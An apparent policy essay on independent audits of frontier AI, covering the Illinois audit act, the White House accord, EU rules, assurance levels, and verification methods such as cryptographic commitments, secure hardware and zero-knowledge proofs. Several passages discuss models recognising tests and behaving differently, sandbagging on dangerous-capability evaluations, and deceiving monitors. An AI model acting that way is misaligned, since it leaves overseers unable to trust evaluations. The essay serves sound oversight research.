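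Outside assessments also take time. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports about three months later, in May and November. A developer that had to wait that long before every release would fall behind a competitor that did not. The Forum notes that repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power, and suggests focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold.

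These reasons support requiring assessors to be qualified, secure and efficient more than they support letting the developer pick one. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were certified, but plants still found lenient ones. A government or an independent body could instead approve a list of AI assessors and assign one to each developer at random, which would prevent developers from choosing the most agreeable assessor even if the list had only three names.

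Anthropic's embedded evaluators also weaken the Forum's practical arguments. Assessors who work on a developer's own equipment have less need to take confidential information off-site, and those already inside do not have to start from scratch before each release. A public body could appoint people to work under the same conditions.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that when evaluators publish only a high-level verdict, it is hard to tell good ones from bad ones, whoever chose them. If they had to publish their evidence and methods, other scientists could see which were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also warns that developers' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, and that the field has no settled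 way to measure the risk.

That warning complicates random assignment. The Gujarat auditors all measured the same pollutants, but METR and a firm that certifies management procedures would conduct completely different audits of the same developer. Whoever assigns the auditor would also have to decide what the auditor examines, because otherwise the developer could limit even a strict auditor to an easy question.

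## Disclosure rules for AI audits: what laws, accords and standards require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, will require the largest frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 and publish the auditor's report. The act specifies what auditors must examine but lets each developer choose its own auditor. In September, six companies made a looser promise at the White House to bring in outside auditors, and they later agreed to do so by the end of 2026.

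Rules like these can require disclosure of the auditor's interests (who paid, and what ties the auditor has), the procedure followed, or the evidence behind the findings. Knowing the auditor's interests helps readers, but only to a limited extent, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

### The Illinois act

The act's audit requirement applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

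The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the act, including whether it has followed its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is audited against. If a developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model and then skips one out of five, its auditor should report the lapse. A rival that promises to consult biologists "where appropriate" might have them test none of its models and still pass. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the use of outside assessors, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

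The audit should also cover some of the developer's public statements, because the same part of the act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rival in the example could violate this ban by advertising its models as thoroughly tested by biologists. But a statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

#### Choosing and paying the auditor

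A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. Owning shares clearly counts, but the act does not define the term, so it may or may not cover Accenture's partnership with Anthropic or the free tokens that METR uses. The act also sets no minimum size for a financial interest, so a strict reading could disqualify an accounting firm because one of its investment funds holds a few Google shares.

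The ban applies to the auditing firm and does not mention its staff. An individual auditor who owns shares in the developer could apparently take part if the report lists the conflict. Apollo Research's rules would, however, keep that person out of the evaluation.

The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still hire someone else the following year, which is the penalty most paid auditors would expect for an adverse finding. The act sets no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor and requires no waiting period before an auditor goes to work for a developer it has audited.

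The duty to publish under the Illinois act begins when the developer receives the audit report, and nothing in the act expressly prevents a developer from dismissing an auditor whose draft looks bad and starting again with another. The act also has no equivalent of the SEC rules under which a listed American company that changes its accountants has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with them.

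The strongest reply to these complaints is that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants' standards already require independence, so this phrase might, for example, bar auditors from auditing a framework they helped write. However, nobody has settled which standards are generally accepted for frontier AI. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence.

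Illinois could have assigned and paid the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, instead of leaving both to developers. The act already charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering it, and the state could collect audit fees the same way.

#### What the auditor may see

The act gives the auditor a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. METR, by contrast, has had to negotiate its access with each company. But the act does not mention interviews or model testing. An auditor could argue that a model is necessary material, and a developer could argue that compliance can mostly be checked from documents.

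To protect its secrets and security, the developer may make auditors read material on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or keeping copies. These precautions are sensible for the design of an unreleased model, but they make the auditor's work harder to check later. Inspectors who review audits of listed American companies depend on the auditor's file, and an AI auditor who had to leave the notes behind might have little to show a similar inspector.

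#### What goes into the report

The act requires more detail about the auditor than about the model. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the firm manages them. It must also describe the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report, which ties their reputation to the result.

Unlike the rules for listed American companies, the act does not require disclosure of what the audit cost or what else the developer buys from the same firm.

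The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and suggest improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. This assessment could reveal problems that a list of deviations would miss.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, along with a high-level summary that the developer writes. Most people will probably read only the summary. If the auditor found three serious lapses, the developer could mention them after several paragraphs about its own strengths, although omitting them entirely might break the ban on misleading statements.

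#### Redactions, and what the state sees

The developer decides what to remove from the published report, but may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

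These rules would help readers notice that something was missing, but not whether it mattered. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could say which important evidence it was unable to discuss. The Illinois act does not give auditors that right, and it lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on them.

Under the act, the state also gets only a redacted copy of the report, which the developer sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Another clause gives both offices access to the report "upon request", but again with redactions, so it seems to add nothing to what they already have. Officials who suspect that a developer has hidden an adverse finding by labeling it a trade secret cannot see it just by asking.

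The act exempts full reports from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain some of them anyway. The act also exempts the auditor's notes and working papers if they reach the state. The attorney general could presumably seek such documents in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a developer would be reluctant to give the state secrets that a competitor could then request. But if the state may keep a full report confidential, it is hard to see how withholding the report from the state protects the developer. Officials will already receive other sensitive material in confidence, including the developer's summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

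#### Staff who report faults

The act forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents; others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also let the covered employees complain anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

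The act protects employees who take their concerns to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor. A safety engineer who tells the auditor about a hidden test result therefore has less explicit protection than one who tells the attorney general, though the auditor may be best placed to understand the result. The act also does not expressly protect the auditor's own staff if they break a confidentiality agreement to warn the state.

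One clause meant to keep employees' reports out of public records appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts reports made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions may still protect these reports.

#### Fines

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's audit rules, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, publishing a report that does not meet the requirements, or breaking its own framework. An adverse finding could therefore become evidence against the developer that paid for the audit, which gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

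The fines may be smaller than the cost of a thorough audit, which Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate at $1 million or more for one lasting several months. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore save money even after paying the maximum fine, though it would still face bad publicity and a larger fine the next time. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in sales up to $300 million, which is 100 times the $3 million fine.

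### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the same thing, and give the results to an independent committee of its board.

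Like the Illinois audit, this one measures a company partly against its own choices. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, an alarm designed to go off only when a model tries to reach the internet could operate as intended and still miss a model that misuses a connection it already has.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, with no promise that the public will see it. Reporting to directors has some value because they can demand changes that an outside reader cannot, but they also have a stake in the company's reputation and share price.

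The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The headline of Nolan (2026), *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*, also describes the accord as self-policing. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

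#### The deadlines

The original accord had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
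| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The timetable has no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and may be tempted to ask the auditors to help write them. That would create a self-review threat. A company could avoid this by hiring one firm to advise and another to audit, but the timetable does not require it.

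#### Who counts as independent

Avani Desai (2026) made the most direct criticism of the accord's audit clause in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune. She pointed out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wanted auditors to disclose commercial relationships before starting work, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews.

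Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management of AI in 2025, and the article disclosed that Schellman sells this kind of assurance. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably send business to established firms like hers and away from small research groups. Readers can easily check her description of the accord against its short text, so they do not have to rely on her neutrality. Her proposed remedy deserves more caution, because an accredited firm may be good at checking management procedures but know little about how a model might deceive its monitors. She acknowledged that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

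#### Other federal plans

The government has been less open about its own plans for evaluating models. In August 2026, the White House reviewed an evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it to the public (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Some secrecy about test questions is justified, but outsiders cannot tell what passing means if the standards are secret too.

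Congress might replace these arrangements with a law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, opens with a title on governing frontier AI. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act if the federal rules on audits and incident reports are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord would be a poor substitute because it doesn't require a public report or limits on the auditor's financial ties.

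### California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, resembles the Illinois act but does not require an audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

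New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors, but neither became law that year. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would have helped readers check an auditor's record, including complaints from earlier clients' staff. SB 813, in its first version, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the body most likely to grant it.

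The EU gives its regulator much more power than Illinois does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents leave it unsure about compliance or when it is investigating a serious risk. It can also demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the developer does not choose them.

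For routine checks, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree, with exceptions, to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, and they usually choose the evaluators themselves. The companies give the Commission any available evaluators' reports, or explain why no evaluators took part. The code requires much less disclosure to the public, who may see only a summary or nothing at all.

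In Illinois, voters and the attorney general will read the same redacted audit report. In the EU, officials can see much more than voters, who have to trust them to act on it. An auditor's finding is more likely to lead to action in the EU, but university researchers have more to examine under the Illinois approach.

### Stricter proposals

Brundage and colleagues want the rules to become stricter as people rely more heavily on an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

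| Level | How the auditor works | Rules on independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, relying mainly on direct evidence | Accreditation, waiting periods between jobs, income from varied sources, and disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with all company activities open to examination | Payment from someone other than the developer, and an overseer who sees full reports | Several million dollars a year |
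| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules. The proposal recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth later that year, but only with large investments.

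An Illinois audit could be thorough enough for the second level, but meeting only the act's minimum requirements would not qualify it for the third, because the developer pays and no overseer has a right to the full report. METR's work at Anthropic is harder to place. METR's funding comes close to meeting the third level's payment rule, but Anthropic can still end METR's access. A single number may not show such differences, so an audit report should also list which conditions the auditor met.

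The levels help readers avoid the common mistake of treating every favorable audit as equally reassuring. An honest first-level auditor may find no problems because the company has hidden its worst results. The proposal also calls for findings to expire when a model or its safeguards change, whereas an Illinois report could be nearly a year old and describe models that customers no longer use.

Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors less dependent on developers by requiring disclosure of financial relationships and using standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before taking certain roles. If a company withheld information without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as a sceptical judge would if a candidate failed to produce a tally sheet. Companies could correct factual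 errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would address a weakness in the Illinois act, which does not fine auditors for careless work. But the nonprofit would need access to auditors' files, so developers could no longer stop auditors from keeping the necessary records. It would also need protection from the kind of political pressure that may have softened inspections of accounting firms.

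Many contributors to the proposal have a stake in it, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, all of which could gain work, influence or customers if audits became routine. The proposal would also impose rules on many of these organisations, including limits on whom they could work for and how they could earn money. Not all contributors endorse every claim in the proposal.

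Evaluators have also begun to set standards for themselves. AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can cite it when refusing a contract that gives the developer too much control. Besides the loophole for evaluators owned by a competitor, its weakness is that a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator that doesn't follow them.

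### How the rules compare

The table's last column shows what each rule can reveal about an audit: interests, procedure or evidence. The table includes the proposal's third level because it is the lowest at which someone other than the developer pays for the audit.

| Rule | Illinois act | White House accord | EU law and code | Brundage and colleagues, level 3 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
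| Appointment | Developer chooses an auditor with no financial interest in it | Company chooses | Developer usually chooses, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | Several accredited auditors on long contracts | Interests |
| Payment | Developer pays, whatever the result | No stated limits | Developer usually pays the evaluators it chooses | Someone else pays | Interests |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No stated minimum | Commission can demand access to the model | All company activities | Procedure |
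| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Report to a board committee | Sometimes a public summary | Summary or redacted report | Procedure and some evidence |
| Redaction | Developer decides and gives reasons, and the state sees the same version as the public | No stated rules | Commission sees more than the public | Overseer sees the full report | Procedure, while withholding evidence |
| Protection for people who report faults | Certain safety staff | None stated | EU whistleblower law, which can also cover contractors' staff | Protected channels and possibly rewards | Evidence, usually to officials first |

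## Secrecy: how far an AI audit can be opened to outside checking

All the disclosure rules for AI audits let someone withhold evidence from the public. Election offices must also keep each person's vote secret, but the losing candidate can still check who won. AI auditors could copy several of the steps that make this possible, but they have no equivalent of a paper ballot.

### Six steps of an election audit

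The table lists the six main steps of a risk-limiting audit and shows how far AI audits have a counterpart to each. None of the steps has a full counterpart.

| Step in an election audit | In an AI audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed record made before the audit | Partial | A developer can fix which model it submits, but customers usually cannot confirm that they are using the same one |
| A complete list to sample from | Partial | A developer can list its test runs, but nobody can list everything that users might ask a model |
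| Public random selection | Missing | Auditors generally choose their tests by judgement and often keep them private |
| An agreed definition of a correct result | Missing | Experts disagree about what makes a model safe and how to measure it |
| A stated chance of error | Partial | An auditor can give a margin of error for a test score, but not for the conclusion that a model is safe |
| An automatic remedy | Missing | The developer usually decides what to do about an adverse finding |

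Random selection would be the easiest missing step to add. An auditor could write 5,000 test questions and, once the developer has frozen the model, roll dice in public to choose 500 of them. The developer could not prepare the model specifically for those 500, and the auditor could not pick the easiest or the hardest.

Auditors could also draw at random from a developer's records, but this works less well than with ballots. Unless a race is very close, a wrong winner means the machines miscounted many ballots, so a modest sample will probably reveal the problem. With AI, a single failure in a hundred thousand runs may matter. If only three of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched had contained an intrusion, an outside auditor who drew 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to check about 89,000.

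### Safety has no full hand count

Bernhard and colleagues point out that an election office could meet a 5% risk limit with almost no statistics, by doing a full hand count with 95% probability and accepting the machine's result otherwise. The guarantee comes from the full count, which settles who won as long as the ballots are sound, while sampling only reduces the work.

No number of tests settles whether an AI model is safe, even if an auditor who is unsure after 500 tests runs 5,000 more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. METR and Anthropic could study much of the same evidence and still disagree about an early-warning threshold, whereas two observers rarely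 disagree about a ballot.

A ballot also stays the same when somebody examines it, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic looks for this by examining its models' internal workings during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the test records for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Opus 5, an earlier model, the figure was 32%. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A model might be more careful when it thinks somebody is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists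 as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A hacked voting machine could likewise count correctly during a test and miscount on election day, which is why officials check the paper record of the votes instead. The closest equivalent in an AI audit is a record of what the model did in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Auditors can study such records, as METR and its partners did with about 250,000 conversations with Claude. But the records contain users' private information, and few exist for a model that has not yet been released.

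### Whom the secrets protect

Ballot secrecy protects voters from bribery and threats. Bernhard and colleagues explain that encrypting the votes alone would not be enough, because a voter could reveal the contents to a buyer. Only the link between a person and a ballot is secret, so observers can still look at the ballots and check the total, and the election office cannot use secrecy as an excuse to hide a bad count.

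AI developers have several reasons for secrecy, which protect different people:

- Trade secrets protect the developer from competitors.
- Security details, such as how the developer guards its models, protect the developer and its customers from attackers.
- Dangerous knowledge, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen, endangers everyone if it gets out.
- Private conversations belong to the users who had them.

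The last two are the most like ballot secrecy, because the secret mainly protects people other than the audited party, and an auditor can usually leave it out and still report the finding. For example, a report can say that a model gave usable instructions in 40 of 200 attempts without including the instructions. With trade secrets, the sensitive facts and the finding may be hard to separate, as with the evidence on AI-assisted research that Anthropic kept out of METR's November assessment. The developer then has an honest reason to withhold exactly what a reader needs, but a developer that only wants to avoid embarrassment can give the same reason.

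Auditors also keep secrets. Buck distinguishes assessments where the company's information is secret from those where the assessor's is. He puts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in the first group. Tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute belong in the second, because the assessors do not reveal their methods or questions. As with Gray Swan's private questions, this secrecy stops developers from training on the tests but leaves outsiders unable to judge the tests.

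Buck also distinguishes a report that states a private fact from one that gives only a conclusion based on private facts. If an auditor writes that a model completed 75 of 500 hacking tasks, readers have to trust the number but can decide for themselves how worrying it is. If the auditor writes only that things look fine, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement too. An auditor who cannot publish the evidence can still help readers a good deal by publishing the numbers.

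Buck describes a drawback of the proposal that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds information. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, gave Google a poor score on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible, since they knew more than its raters did. Lowering scores for nondisclosure gives companies a reason to disclose more, but the scores are then no longer the rater's best estimate of the danger.

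### Checking a claim without publishing the secret

#### Fixing the test and the model in advance

The easiest remedy is for the auditor to register the test before running it, by publishing the questions or tasks, the pass mark, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. Readers can then see whether anyone changed the pass mark or dropped an inconvenient test.

Medical trials give some idea of the effect of registering plans in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found that 57% of those published before 2000, when researchers seldom registered their plans, reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later, when registration had become standard. Other things changed over the same years, but registration leaves researchers fewer ways to find a benefit, because they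 can no longer choose their measure of success after seeing the data.

Publishing test questions in advance would spoil many AI tests. A cryptographic commitment lets the auditor keep the questions secret and later prove that they haven't changed. The auditor runs the questions, together with a random number, through a program that produces a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Nobody can read the questions from the string, and the auditor cannot later produce different questions that match it. When the auditor reveals the questions and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same string.

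A developer can seal a model in the same way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an insurance company that could pass an audit and then quietly switch to another model. A commitment prevents the switch if each answer customers receive comes with evidence that the committed model produced it. But in the workflow the article examines, the company sees the audit's data before it commits to a model, which would give a dishonest company time to build one that does well on exactly that data. Election officials avoid this mistake by publishing their list of ballots before they roll the dice.

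A commitment proves that something has not changed, but it doesn't show whether that thing was good. It also covers only what the developer includes in it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an AI provider could save money without its customers noticing, such as running a compressed version of the model, changing its hidden instructions or giving it less time to reason. A developer that committed only to the model itself could still change the instructions or cut the reasoning time.

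#### Secure hardware

Someone still has to run the test, and a developer may not want to hand its model to an auditor who does not want to hand over the questions. Both can send them to a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

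1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The hardware proves to the developer and the auditor which software it is running.
3. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted.
4. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, along with digital fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.
5. The signed result goes into a public log.

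A customer who later uses the model on similar hardware can get a signed confirmation that it is the model recorded in the log. Neither side has to trust the other, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because the developer never sees them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware for the same purpose, which would show each side only the result.

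The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. This model is far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers still had to compress it to fit. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost 48 times as much per token. Most of this overhead came from using general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected secure graphics chips could cut it to about five times, and Song cites a test in which one such chip lost 3% to 15% of its speed.

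The main objection is that readers now have to trust the company that makes or runs the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon. For frontier developers it would often be Nvidia, which has its own stake because it sells them their chips. The auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let each reader decide which to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would take one to four years before hardware could confirm that a developer had trained, tested and released the same model. It left open whether existing AI chips could ever be secure enough.

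#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it. For an AI model, the calculation is the one that turns a question into an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify whether companies comply with future limits on the pace of AI development.

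Several other groups published systems in 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a model's reply but does not fully hide the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves work by proving only some parts of the calculation, most of them chosen at random. As recently as March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system at more than six minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

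| System | Largest model | Time or cost | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 normally | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| FlashProve, Anthropic | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 110 tokens a second, at 72 to 94 times the normal cost | Yes |
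| Sable, Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, or 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion parameters | 5 of the model's 163 parts in 21 minutes | No |

These costs are already low enough for some tests. At Solberg's price, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64, far less than an auditor's fee. Sable has handled up to 16,384 tokens at once and FlashProve 1,024, but a test in which an AI agent works for hours on a hacking task can run to millions. Neither proves what happened on the computers that the agent was attacking.

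FlashProve's proofs also have limited coverage. According to Solberg, a proof checks only one token by default, and an optional setting checks the whole reply by a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system and so has a stake in the comparison, but both systems are public, so the description is easy to check.

Both systems also run their proofs on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because AI models normally use rounded decimals and the rounding varies slightly from one machine to another. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86% of the time. On a broad exam of general knowledge, whole-number versions of two other models scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals. If a developer proved a score of 19% against a threshold of 20%, the model it sells could therefore still be above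 the threshold.

Song proposes checking the original calculation instead, within a tolerance for rounding, and proving only a random sample of it. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. The check is enough to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for a whole reply, but not one that cheats on a small part of it. The largest complete model Song tested had only 4 billion parameters, and that run used reduced sampling.

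Similar methods can test claims about training, which would help if a developer denied having trained a model on the auditor's questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, but at that size its proof for 512 tokens took about 131 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so a proof could only spot-check a large training run.

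The proofs depend on software, which can have bugs. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had designed a quantum program efficient enough to break a common kind of encryption in as little as nine minutes. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that it had designed an even better program, although it had not. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the firm exploited mistakes in Google's code. Google fixed the mistakes, and its scientific claim was unaffected, but a dishonest company could have used the same trick to support a false claim.

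To guard against this, FlashProve's designers had a computer check the mathematics and released two separate programs for verifying proofs. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked mathematics and the working code all match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Jamroga and colleagues suggest that people can reasonably trust software that checks elections if its purpose and inputs are public, because anyone who doubts it can write their own version. A sceptic could do the same with FlashProve's verifier, though few people have the skill.

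#### A second auditor

A second auditor who repeats the test can catch a first auditor who was careless, biased or bribed, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. The repeat costs about as much as the original and needs the same access, so either the developer must agree to it or a law must require it. The second auditor should not depend on the first for work or on the developer's goodwill.

Two runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding and because some words are sampled at random. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to distinguish these differences from those caused by switching the model. The first run saves a record of the model's inner workings, of only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone who has the model can then process the same text again and compare the result with the record. In the paper's tests, this caught every change to the model,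 its instructions or its precision, with no false alarms, on several kinds of hardware. The method suits a second auditor working inside the company, but not the public, who do not have the model.

#### Two versions of the report

Brundage and colleagues would let some regulators see the full report while the public gets a redacted one. They also suggest using AI to summarise records too sensitive for even the auditor to read, though readers would then have to trust that AI.

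When a regulator has the full report, the public can be assured that someone outside the company has seen what is missing from the published version, but nobody else can check whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it. If the auditor also published a commitment to the full report on the day it was finished, a court or a later government could confirm that nobody had rewritten it after an accident.

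### A worked example: a score below the danger threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 20% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. It announces that its new model completed 75 of 500 such tasks, or 15%.

| What supports the claim | What readers know | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bare statement | The developer is willing to say this in public | Almost anything, including the score |
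| An auditor's signature | An outsider says that the score is right | The auditor may be lenient, or the developer may have supplied a weaker model |
| A committed model and a registered test | Nobody changed the model, the tasks or the threshold after seeing the score | The auditor may have run or marked the test badly |
| A second auditor's repeat | The score does not depend on one auditor's work | Both tests may have been too weak, or the model may have held back |

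Readers who see only the statement cannot rule out that the developer ran five tests and reported the lowest score, or chose the 20% threshold after seeing a score of 15%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates developers' own reports as providing "very little confidence" by themselves. A law against misleading statements would make lying riskier, but reporting only the most flattering of five true scores might be legal.

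An auditor's signature can be trusted only as far as the auditor is independent and skilled. Even an excellent auditor may not know whether the tested model is the one customers will get. Pogorelec mentions this problem as a reason for systems like FlashProve.

For the third version of the claim, the developer publishes a commitment to its model on 1 March. The auditor publishes a commitment to 5,000 tasks. It also openly registers the 20% threshold, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. On 2 March they roll dice to choose 500 of the tasks. The model again completes 75 of them.

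Because the tasks are a random sample, the auditor can give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The model would therefore probably complete between 12% and 18% of all 5,000 tasks, which is below the threshold. With only 100 tasks, the margin would be 7 points and the true figure could be above 20%. This margin is the closest an AI audit comes to a risk limit, but it accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn. If the 500 tasks and the model's answers are not too dangerous to release, the auditor can publish them later so that other experts can check the marking. If the test ran in secure hardware, readers also have evidence that the auditor used the committed model and did not invent the answers.

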